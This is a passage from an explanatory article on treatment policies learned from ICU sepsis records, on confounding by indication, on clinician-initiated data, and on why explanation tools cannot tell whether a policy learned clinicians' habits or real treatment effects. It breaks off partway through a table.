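# Can explanation tools show that a clinical treatment policy has learned clinicians' habits instead of treatment effects?

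## Treatment policies learned from patient records, and the tools that explain them

In machine learning for medicine, a treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment. A computer can learn such a rule from hospital records of what clinicians measured, what treatments they gave and how the patients fared. Researchers have learned policies this way for mechanical ventilation, low blood pressure and, in many papers, sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's harmful response to an infection.

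Many of these policies are neural networks, which store their rules in thousands of fitted numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. Researchers therefore use explanation tools, which show which inputs, past cases or internal quantities a trained model's output depends on. They have a particular reason to examine medical policies, because clinicians choose treatments based on the patient's condition, so treatment and prognosis are correlated in the records. A policy learned from these records may reproduce clinicians' habits, or may attribute deaths caused by the illness to a drug.

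### One patient in the records

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman is admitted to intensive care with pneumonia and sepsis. Her mean arterial pressure has dropped to 58 mmHg, and her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, is 4.1 mmol/L. Her clinicians can raise her blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) gives the consensus definition of septic shock, which she meets if, after adequate fluid, she still needs vasopressors to maintain a mean pressure of 65 mmHg and her lactate stays above 2 mmol/L.

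Her measurements arrive at irregular times, so researchers first divide the stay into windows of equal length. The usual length is four hours, which most later work adopted from the AI Clinician, a sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) follow each stay from up to 28 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it, or at most 20 windows of four hours each. From each window they take 33 measurements that change over time and five facts about the patient and her circumstances.

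The *state* is the summary of the patient used to make the next decision. It can be as simple as the latest window's numbers. Sun and Tang instead train a recurrent network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, to compress all observations and doses so far into a short list of numbers. The policy cannot use anything the summary leaves out. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give the example of predicting a patient's response to a vasopressor, where the last dose may be enough, or one may need the total over the stay or a record of each dose, depending on the clinical problem.

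An *action* is what the clinicians give in the window that follows. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) lists salt solutions, colloids and blood products as fluids, and norepinephrine, epinephrine, vasopressin, dopamine and phenylephrine as vasopressors. The usual scheme sorts the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window into five levels each, where the lowest level means none was given. This makes 25 possible actions. Under Sun and Tang's boundaries, our patient's 700 mL of fluid and peak vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute are both at level 2, counting from zero.

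The *reward* is the number that the learning process maximizes. Sun and Tang set it to 100 if the patient survives and 0 if she dies, with no intermediate rewards. Other designs also reward improved measurements during treatment. The choice of reward determines which policy counts as best. A reward based only on survival doesn't distinguish a patient who leaves hospital on dialysis from one who leaves without it.

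A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, describes how clinicians chose treatments in the records. It combines the decisions of many doctors over many shifts and was never written down, so researchers have to estimate it.

Finally, the *value function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, estimates the total reward to expect if the patient receives action $a$ now and policy $\pi$ chooses every action afterwards. If survival earns a reward of 100, a value of 72 means a predicted 72% chance that the patient lives. Designers often shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, which slightly complicates this interpretation. With a factor of 0.99 per window, survival ten windows away counts for about 90 instead of 100.

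### Copying clinicians, or maximising a reward

*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict clinicians' choices from the state. Sun and Tang do this by finding the most similar past states and counting the doses clinicians gave in them. If 40 of the 100 nearest cases received the level-2, level-2 combination, its estimated probability is 0.4. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) uses decision trees instead. Plain cloning does not use outcomes, so a dose that clinicians gave often would get a high probability even if it killed everyone who received it.

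*Offline reinforcement learning* does use outcomes. It looks for the policy that collects the most reward, from past records alone, without trying treatments on patients. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the use of a half-trained policy on patients out of the question. Most clinical work relies on some form of Q-learning, which Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out formally. The records become a long list of steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Starting from an arbitrary guess, the algorithm moves every value towards

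$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions available next. In the patient's last window the target is simply her outcome. On the next pass the window before it takes on some of that value, and so on backwards, until a decision on the first night carries an estimate of survival days later. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

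Taking the maximum also causes a problem, because to do better than the clinicians, the policy must sometimes do something they did not do, and the records hold no outcome for that. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, with a model fitted to one pattern of behaviour and used under another. An action that clinicians hardly ever chose in some state may get a high value purely through error, and the maximum will select it. A common defence is to forbid such actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the algorithm that Sun and Tang use, excludes any dose whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold. Some resemblance to clinicians is therefore a deliberate safety measure, so resemblance alone is poor evidence of a fault.

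### Scoring a policy that has treated nobody

Designers of a new policy want to know how patients would fare under it before anyone uses it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records that clinicians produced under their own policy. Tang and Wiens (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is also a counterfactual question, since the new policy may choose a different action than the clinicians did in the same state.

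Weighted importance sampling keeps the real outcomes and changes how much each patient counts. For every window it divides the probability that the new policy gives to the clinician's actual dose by the probability that the behaviour policy gives to it, and it multiplies these ratios over the stay:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

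Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward. Suppose our patient's first dose has probability 0.8 under the new policy and 0.4 under the clinicians', and her second has 0.1 and 0.5. Her weight is $(0.8/0.4) \times (0.1/0.5) = 0.4$, so her outcome counts less than half as much as an average patient's. If the new policy always picks a single dose, any patient whose clinicians chose a different dose even once gets weight zero, so over long stays few patients may still have any weight. Researchers soften such policies by allowing a small probability of other doses. They also compute an effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single patient has all the weight.

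Fitted Q-evaluation learns a value function for the policy under test instead of using the weights. It works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the actions this policy would take next rather than the best available action. The score is the average value over the patients' first states after enough passes. Ren and Liao treat the score as a measure of how closely a policy imitates clinicians. That does not fit Tang and Wiens's definition, because the method estimates reward, and a policy that departs from clinicians can in principle outscore them. Ren and Liao's worry is still partly sound, because the method has no information beyond the records, and misleading records can make the score misleading in the same direction.

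As Matsson and colleagues state, importance sampling gives a trustworthy answer only if clinicians at least sometimes gave whatever treatment the new policy recommends, and if the state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Why records are not a trial

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to get the drug or not by chance, as if by a coin flip. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in deaths beyond what chance would produce reflects the *treatment effect*, which is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and the same patient's outcome without it. By contrast, doctors in the intensive care unit give patients what they think best for them, often guided by the severity of the illness, as Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) observe in *When do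 confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 are severely ill. A drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the others. Clinicians give it to 160 of the severe cases and 40 of the 800 milder ones. Of the 200 treated patients, 66 (33%) die, compared with 96 (12%) of the 800 untreated patients. The drug therefore appears to nearly triple the risk of death, even though it lowers the death rate in both groups.

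Severity here is a *confounder*, something that influences both which treatment a patient gets and how she fares. This form of the problem, in which sicker patients receive more treatment, is called *confounding by indication*. If the records contain severity, an analyst can compare patients who are equally sick and recover the benefit in each group. An analyst cannot do this with a *hidden confounder*, one that is missing from the data. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists disease severity among the things that routine data often capture incompletely, along with lifestyle and whether patients take their medicines.

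Careful design removes some of the difference between records and trials. In *target trial emulation*, researchers write down the trial they would have liked to run, then apply its rules to the records. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* says such a study would admit only patients for whom neither choice is clearly harmful, and would follow them all from the same starting point. The lack of randomisation remains a separate problem. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that the word "emulation" claims too much, because observational data can reproduce neither random assignment nor blinding.

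### Four ways for a policy to go wrong

A policy may imitate a habit. Suppose a hospital gives every septic patient a litre of fluid in the first time window because its admission protocol prescribes it. A policy cloned from that hospital's records will also recommend the litre, although its training never tested whether the fluid helps. Habits can be good, and Matsson and colleagues deliberately build policies from the treatments clinicians choose most often because they think those choices reflect collective expertise. Imitation is a fault when the habit serves custom, convenience or some aim other than the patient's recovery.

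Gottesman and colleagues describe how an algorithm can also attribute the effects of severity to treatment, even when severity is recorded. Most of the sickest patients get aggressive treatment, and many of them die. Hardly any go untreated, so the data link every common dose to bad outcomes but contain almost no outcomes of any kind for "no dose". An algorithm that maximises reward may therefore recommend no treatment for the sickest patients. A patient summary that blurs severity causes a similar error, because it mixes severe and mild cases as the crude comparison above did. This can be corrected with the recorded data by keeping severity in the state and considering only treatments that clinicians have tried on such patients.

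That remedy fails when a confounder is hidden. Ren and Liao give the example of a move to comfort care, in which a family and the doctors agree to stop life-prolonging treatment. The nurses turn down the vasopressors, the lactate keeps rising and the patient dies. Ren and Liao found no label for this decision in the records, so these cases appear only as high lactate alongside falling doses. More patients of the same kind would only strengthen the pattern. Gottesman and colleagues hold that no quantity computed from a dataset can verify that it includes every confounder, and that the claim has to rest on knowledge of the disease and of how clinicians work.

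Finally, a policy may use a record of past care as a stand-in for the patient's condition. Much of a hospital record is *clinician-initiated data*, meaning entries that exist because a clinician decided something, such as to order a test or prescribe a drug. The previous dose is the clearest example. Clinicians usually continue the current treatment, so the last dose predicts the next one very well, and a model can copy it forward and make little use of blood pressure. Ren and Liao call this action leakage. Past doses can still belong in the state, because a patient with a mean pressure of 66 on a high dose of norepinephrine is much sicker than one with the same pressure on no drug. The problem arises when the recommendation follows the old dose even though the patient's condition has changed.

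The four can occur together. For example, withdrawing treatment for comfort care is a habit that a cloned policy can copy, and it is a hidden confounder for a value function. If the model detects the withdrawal from the falling doses, it is also relying on a trace of care.

### What the explanation tools take in and give out

*Feature attribution* takes a trained model and a patient's inputs and returns a score for each input. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, with values from other patients filling in for those still covered. An input's score is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

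$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the average output when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The scores add up to the gap between this patient's output and the average one. If a policy recommends 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor for our patient against an average of 0.05, the 0.15 between them might divide into 0.07 for the previous dose, 0.06 for lactate, 0.05 for blood pressure and minus 0.03 for the rest. Two other methods share the name of attribution. Permutation importance shuffles one column of a whole dataset among patients and measures how much worse the model predicts. A saliency map gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, that is, how far the recommendation would move if the input moved very slightly.

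The meaning of the scores depends on which output they explain. A learning system of this kind contains an estimate of the behaviour policy, a value function and the final policy, and previous dose could matter a lot in one of them and little in another. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest looking for the features that best predict where the recommendation differs from the clinician's choice.

*Feature removal* uses the original training data and procedure to retrain the policy without one input, then compares the two policies. A version that needs less computation blanks the input in the existing model instead. The two methods can give different results because a retrained policy may use other inputs to replace the missing one. For example, a policy retrained without the previous dose can partly reconstruct it from a sudden rise in blood pressure.

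A *surrogate model* is a simple model, often a small decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one. It is fitted to many patients' states and the complex model's recommendations for them. This produces a rule that a person can read, usually with a figure for how often the two models agree. The rule describes the complex model only as well as the two agree, and agreement may be lowest for rare and very sick patients.

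*Counterfactual inputs* are edited records. The user changes our patient's lactate from 4.1 to 8, leaves everything else the same, and notes how the recommended dose changes. Some methods search for the smallest edit that would change the recommendation. Ren and Liao take 24-hour stretches of a stay, set lactate to a fixed value in all six four-hour windows, and repeat this across a range of values to plot treatment against lactate. An edited input shows what the policy would recommend for a different record, but gives no information about what would have happened to the patient under a different treatment. The two are easy to confuse because both are called counterfactuals.

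Some tools identify the *influential training cases* behind a recommendation, which are the past patients whose removal from the training data would have changed it most. They need the model, its training data and the recommendation. Retraining the model without each patient in turn would identify these cases directly but requires a great deal of computation, so practical methods approximate the result. A clinician could then read those patients' charts and might find, for example, that most of the patients ended up in comfort care.

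Two tools work on a network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes a patient's data. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the activations, such as whether the patient had moved to comfort care. The researcher supplies the labels, and the probe's accuracy shows whether they can be recovered from the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. People then try to name each pattern by looking at the patients who trigger it. Information can be present in the activations without affecting the recommendation, so researchers often alter a pattern to see whether the recommendation changes.

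The alternative to all these is a model designed to be readable, such as a short decision tree or a small scoring table. It learns from patient records like any other model, and the rule it produces is its own explanation. Matsson and colleagues favour trees for this reason, and because each branch groups patients whom clinicians treated alike. A reader can check every condition in the tree, but she still needs information from outside it to work out whether the top condition reflects patients' sickness or clinicians' habits.

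### Three questions to put to the evidence

Suppose an attribution method gives our patient's previous vasopressor dose the highest score. Gottesman and colleagues consider reliance on a clinically irrelevant input a useful sign that something is wrong. Previous dose is a harder case because it is clinically relevant, and it leaves three separate questions open.

Whether the policy uses the feature depends only on the trained model. One can edit or block the input and see whether the recommendation changes, without knowing how the model was trained.

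An explanation tool gives a feature the same score whether the policy learned to rely on it because doctors repeat their own orders or because patients on high doses respond differently. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence from outside the trained policy, either the patient records themselves or a second policy trained on records in which clinicians chose differently.

Whether acting on the policy's recommendation would help patients is a question about treatment effects, so answering it requires either a randomised comparison or a good argument that the records contain every confounder. The answer can be yes or no whatever the answers to the other two questions are. A policy may raise the vasopressor dose when lactate climbs only because clinicians did so, and the extra drug may still save the patient. A policy may also have learned from outcomes, and recommend a smaller dose because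 so many of the patients who received the larger one were already dying.

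## How clinicians' judgement is written into the records

Our patient's record contains a lactate of 4.1 because a clinician thought the test worth ordering. The value reflects her blood chemistry, while its presence in the record reflects the clinician's suspicion, and a model can learn from both. Sick patients accumulate many such entries. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients graded by anaesthetists as severely ill had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A model could roughly rank these patients by health just by counting entries.

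### The order and the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, asked whether the order for a laboratory test predicts survival better than the result. They took all 669,452 eligible patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006, and checked whether each was alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common tests, they first modelled survival using age, sex, race and whether the test was in the patient's record, without using its result. The test's presence was significantly associated with survival for 233 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and more likely to live for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

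They then compared the test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race, and timing predicted better than the result in 118 of them (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is sick. Inpatient status explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival.

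The 68% figure depends heavily on knowing how soon a test followed the previous one. When the analysis used a single test per patient, the laboratory value was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104. The result predicted better than the timing for lactate, troponin and the arterial oxygen reading, but worse for creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, which doctors use to grade organ failure in sepsis. Some of the hour's predictive value may also be biological, because certain blood measures rise and fall over the day.

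### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could perform using almost nothing except clinicians' decisions. They separated clinician-initiated data from the rest. They counted a doctor's order for a non-routine laboratory test as clinician-initiated, but not the test's result or any test that everyone on the ward gets.

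They used hospital bills from 42.9 million admissions of more than a day, at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, to isolate the first kind. A bill lists what staff did, without results, vital signs or notes. One heart attack patient's first day, for example, includes two troponin tests, an echocardiogram, a lactate test and heparin. They trained three sets of models. The first used only demographic facts such as age, sex, race and type of insurance. The second added the circumstances of admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. Both were logistic regressions. The third also used every charge up to the end of the first calendar day, which a recurrent network processed as a sequence.

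AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The models using the charges had an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. The published benchmark, which another team had built from full electronic records including notes, vital signs and test results, scored 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86. The charge models' margin over guessing was therefore between 78% and 89% of the benchmark's. The charge models were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of charges, while the benchmark had a full 24 hours of data.

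Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". They describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because it has learned from the order.

The bills show that a model can predict well from clinicians' actions, but the comparison does not establish whether the benchmark models relied on those actions. The benchmark came from other patients, at two hospitals, so differences of a few hundredths cannot be attributed to the inputs. The benchmark models also had access to notes and orders, so the study contains no model restricted to physiology. The two simpler sets of models already achieved most of the benchmark's performance, so much of the 0.89 may come from factors such as age.

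*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compares charting frequency with vital signs as predictors in the same intensive care patients. The study used 63,285 admissions from eICU, a database that pools records from 208 American hospitals, to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. One model used only how often staff had charted each kind of observation over the preceding day, not the readings. It reached an AUC of 0.67, as did a standard warning score computed from the vital signs. A model with both kinds of input reached 0.71, so charting frequency contains predictive information that the score lacks. But the score is a crude summary of physiology, with fixed points for each range of heart rate or blood pressure, and a stronger physiological model might have matched the combined one.

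Relying on such traces is not necessarily harmful. Wan and colleagues cite a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system that draws partly on nurses' charting patterns. Patients on the units that used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death. However, the trial tested the algorithm together with staff training and the display, and the system alerted staff to patients at risk but did not choose treatments.

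### Withholding the treatments

These studies share a method that doesn't require inspecting a model's internals. Researchers sort the inputs into groups, train models on different groups and compare their performance. If a model does well on one group alone, that group is sufficient for the prediction. To test whether the group is also necessary, researchers have to remove all of its features at once.

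In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) withheld treatment data from some of their models. They used records of 33,779 patients from eICU and from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The models predicted how a sepsis patient's severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours, on three standard severity scores. One group of models learned from the patient's state and the fluid and vasopressor doses that clinicians gave over the coming hours. In a second group, the researchers replaced every future dose with the average dose, so that the models could learn nothing from it. A third group had the doses without the state. The researchers trained each configuration from three random starts, for a total of 81 models.

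Models trained on true doses predicted the severity score about as well as models that were not. At test time, the researchers also shuffled the doses across records or set them all to zero. The typical error varied by no more than 0.1 standard deviations of the severity score across these conditions. The researchers call the results preliminary and did not report a formal significance test.

One explanation is that the state already determines the dose, so the dose adds no information. Park and colleagues checked this by training models to predict doses from the state. Those models did poorly, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead, so clinicians' doses do vary for a given state. Park and colleagues favour the explanation that this variation is too small to affect outcomes measurably, because a range of doses works about equally well for a given patient. They also consider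 the possibilities that few treatments are safe enough to try, that filling in missing values made patients look more alike than they were, and that unrecorded differences between patients, or chance, drive the outcomes. Their models may also have failed to learn how to use the doses.

The null result is hard to interpret for two more reasons. The state included earlier treatments, and clinicians tend to continue what they are doing, so the model's inputs already contained some information about the coming doses. Confounding by indication could also hide a real effect, because patients who get more of a drug may be sicker in ways the records don't show, and this could cancel out the drug's benefit in the data.

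A newer paper, *PatientWM* (2026), seems to contradict Park and colleagues. It reports that removing treatment inputs cut its model's AUC from 0.797 to 0.607 on seven outcomes in an older edition of the Boston data. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.076 to 0.202, which is suspiciously high. The precision figures for the weakest versions suggest that these outcomes occurred in fewer than a tenth of cases, and a model that gave every patient the average risk would then score below 0.09. Removing the treatments therefore made the predictions worse than the loss of information can explain. Blanking inputs that a trained model expects can have this effect, so the drop in performance is poor evidence of how much the treatments contribute.

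### Writing in the opposite drug

Researchers can also insert treatments instead of removing them. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 79-million-parameter model on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients from one Massachusetts health system. The model learns to continue a record event by event, much as a language model continues a text. To estimate a risk, the researchers generate 50 possible futures and count how often the outcome occurs. The model's average AUC across 19 outcomes was 0.836, about the same as the 0.834 achieved by the best of 144 conventional models.

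They then wrote drug orders into patients' records and watched how the model's forecasts changed. They had chosen controls in advance, including drugs with known side effects, a drug that should do nothing, and pairs of drugs with opposite actions. The forecasts showed the known side effects and barely changed for the inert drug. But when they compared a drug with its opposite, both changed the forecast of the measurement that the first drug is meant to correct in the same way.

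Lyu and colleagues say this result is expected if the model treats an order as a sign of illness. Clinicians start a vasopressor when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so a model trained on their records may forecast lower pressure when a vasopressor order appears. This experiment is more informative than withholding the orders would be, because the correct direction of the effect is known from pharmacology. A model that ignored drugs would not have predicted the side effects correctly. The model's high AUC did not reveal the problem.

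### Why the two kinds of data cannot be fully separated

All of these comparisons assume that the inputs can be divided into traces of clinicians' decisions and measures of physiology. Once treatment begins, vital signs are both. If our patient's clinicians adjust her norepinephrine to keep her mean pressure just above 65, her readings settle around 66 or 67 for the night, and even a model without drug doses among its inputs can learn that a pressure this steady usually means the patient is on a vasopressor. Likewise, an order for norepinephrine indicates that her pressure was low. Two groups of inputs may therefore predict equally well because they contain the same information.

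For laboratory tests there is a proof that the separation fails. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, consider a test that clinicians order partly because of what they expect it to show. Let $S$ be 1 if they order a lactate test and 0 if they do not, let $V$ be the patient's true lactate level, and let $Y$ be the outcome. The information that lactate carries about the outcome, once we know whether anyone ordered the test, can lie anywhere between

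$$P(S{=}1)\,I(Y;V \mid S{=}1) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S{=}1)\,I(Y;V \mid S{=}1) + P(S{=}0)\,H(Y \mid S{=}0).$$

Here $I$ is the information one quantity gives about another, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the outcome. At the lower end of the range, measuring lactate in the untested patients would have given no information about their outcomes, and at the upper end it would have removed almost all the uncertainty. The records are consistent with both because they contain no lactate values for those patients, so adding more records of the same kind does not narrow the range.

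Analysts often replace missing lactate results with a code such as −1, which makes the problem worse. The lactate column then shows exactly who was tested, so an importance score for "lactate" combines the test result with the decision to order the test. Estimating the missing values helps only partly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in whichever of 39 blood measures a patient lacks, but notes that the prediction model can still partly infer which measures were taken. The proof by Shahin and colleagues no longer applies when staff test every patient, because the decision to order a test then carries no information.

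### From predictions to treatment policies

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that predict what will happen to patients, and only part of it carries over to policies. Policies learn from the same kinds of records, often from the same databases, so they can also pick up traces of clinicians' judgement. A value function predicts outcomes, so it can use a clinician's order as a sign of illness, just as a risk model does. Consistent with this, researchers have found a sepsis policy that relies on the previous fluid dose.

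The consequences differ, though. A risk model that treats a 4 am blood test as bad news may be right, and the prediction may be useful. Even the well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk was correct about what happened to them under the intensive care they usually got. A policy has to compare treatments for the same patient. One can split its value function into two parts,

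$$Q(s,a) = b(s) + d(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the patient's average outlook across the available treatments and $d(s,a)$ is the amount by which treatment $a$ raises or lowers it. The outlook might range from 20 to 95 between patients, while two doses for our patient differ by only two points, say 72 against 70. A score such as AUC depends mostly on $b$, because it compares patients with one another. The policy's choice depends entirely on $d$, since $b$ is the same for every dose. A model can therefore rank patients very well and still prefer the wrong dose for each of them. If doses affect the recorded outcomes as little as Park and colleagues found, the gaps in $d$ are small, and a modest amount of confounding is enough to reverse them.

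## What an explanation can show in principle

When confounding makes a value function rank two doses in the wrong order, an explanation tool can display the wrong ranking because the trained model contains it. But a wrong ranking can look exactly like a right one. A hypothetical example with one recorded patient state and one yes-or-no treatment is enough to prove this.

### Two worlds with the same records

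Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts up to the treatment decision. Clinicians give 500 of them a drug, and 270 (54%) survive. The other 500 do not get the drug, and 380 (76%) survive.

In world A, half of the patients are frail. Their frailty was not recorded, but clinicians could see it at the bedside, and they treated 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust ones. The drug raises survival from 40% to 50% among the frail and from 80% to 90% among the robust.

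| World A | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 450 | 225 | 50 | 20 |
| Robust | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 270 | 500 | 380 |

In world B, clinicians choose at random, perhaps because two teams with different habits admit patients on alternate days. Here the drug does harm, and 54% of patients survive with it, compared with 76% without it.

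The learning algorithm receives only the bottom row of the table, which is the same in both worlds. It estimates a value of 0.54 for treating and 0.76 for withholding, so its policy withholds the drug. In world B this is the right choice and raises survival by 22 points compared with treating everyone. In world A, 60% of patients would survive without the drug and 70% with it, so the policy lowers survival by 10 points compared with treating everyone. Off-policy evaluation does not reveal the difference. Importance sampling gives the treated patients zero weight and predicts 76% survival in both worlds, an apparent improvement on the 65% that clinicians achieved. In world A, survival would fall to 60%.

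Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, construct a similar pair of worlds. One has no hidden factor, the other has a hidden factor with two equally common values, and the best action differs between them. They use the term *compatible world* for any account of hidden factors, choices and outcomes that reproduces the observed data.

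### Why no tool can tell them apart

Let $D$ be the records, $L$ the training procedure and $T$ the explanation tool. Training produces a model $M = L(D, U)$, where $U$ stands for any random numbers used along the way. The tool then produces an explanation

$$E = T(M, D, V),$$

where $V$ stands for the tool's own random numbers. Worlds A and B generate $D$ with the same probabilities, and the random numbers do not depend on the world. It follows that $E$ has the same probabilities in both worlds. If the records and random numbers happen to be identical, so is the explanation.

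An analyst who uses $E$ to decide whether the policy is harmful will raise an alarm with the same probability $p$ in world A, where the alarm is correct, and in world B, where it is false. Her sensitivity is therefore $p$ and her specificity is $1-p$. She could do equally well by ignoring the explanation and raising alarms at random with probability $p$.

The proof doesn't depend on how $T$ works, so it covers SHAP, retraining without a feature, surrogate trees, sparse autoencoders and lists of influential patients. It also covers policies that people can read directly, since the rule "withhold the drug" is equally readable in both worlds. More patients don't help, because they only make the estimates of 54% and 76% more precise. Pace and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty *delphic*. It remains even with infinite data, and they distinguish it from chance in outcomes and from error caused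 by limited data.

The problem extends beyond the example of worlds A and B. Any set of records, however detailed, is compatible with a world without confounding. In that world, clinicians choose treatments at random with the frequencies observed in each recorded state, and each treatment causes the outcomes that followed it. An analyst therefore cannot prove from records alone that a hidden confounder is present, and needs a further assumption or further data.

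A tool that takes $M$ as input can still show whether the policy uses a recorded feature. But the policy withholds the drug in world A because clinicians reserved it for frail patients, and in world B because the drug kills people. A tool that can't tell the two worlds apart can't show why the policy learned its rule or whether following the rule would help patients.

The proof no longer applies if a researcher adds information. If she reads the original charts of the patients whose data most influenced the model, she may find nurses' remarks about frailty that the model never received. Labels for a probe are also new data if someone assigns them by reading the notes. The tool helps her choose which charts to read, but the evidence that distinguishes the worlds comes from the charts.

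### When records are enough

If the hospital had recorded frailty, the analyst could see every row of the table. She would find that survival is 10 percentage points higher with the drug in each group, and could average over the groups to get 70% with the drug and 60% without it. World B would now produce different records, because its clinicians treat frail and robust patients at the same rate.

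In general, let $X$ be the recorded state, $A$ the treatment given and $Y(a)$ the outcome that a patient would have under treatment $a$. If the treatment means the same thing for every patient, two conditions are sufficient:

$$Y(a) \perp A \mid X \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A=a \mid X=x) > 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ that occurs.}$$

Importance sampling relies on the same two conditions. The first, which holds if the state includes all the confounders, means that among patients with the same recorded state the clinician's choice carries no information about how they would have fared under either option. The survival rate if everyone received treatment $a$ is then

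$$P(Y(a)=1) = \sum_x P(X=x)\,P(Y=1 \mid A=a, X=x).$$

The second condition is that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment to patients in every state. Analysts can check this by counting, but the counts shrink quickly over a long stay. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, and on average only 25 of them had received the learned policy's choice in every window. Even a policy that always took clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

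The first condition can also fail because the state loses detail about a recorded confounder. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original was 14%. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of one of these policies could describe a rule that a different random start would have replaced.

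Adding frailty to the records also doesn't rule out other confounders. Among the frail patients, clinicians may have withheld the drug from those who had asked for limited treatment, in which case the two-worlds argument applies within that group. Pace and colleagues mention other ways to identify the effect, such as using data from deliberate interventions or a measured stand-in for the hidden factor. Each needs its own assumptions. Statistical methods can also bound the bias from a hidden confounder, given an assumed limit on its strength.

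### Four things to explain

With frailty recorded, the correct policy in world A gives everyone the drug. SHAP gives frailty a score of zero for the chosen action because the action never changes, even though frailty strongly affects survival and largely determined what clinicians did. The table shows frailty's score for a frail patient on four outputs. Because frailty is the only input, each score is the output for this patient minus the average output.

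| Output explained | Frail | Robust | Average | Score of frailty for a frail patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
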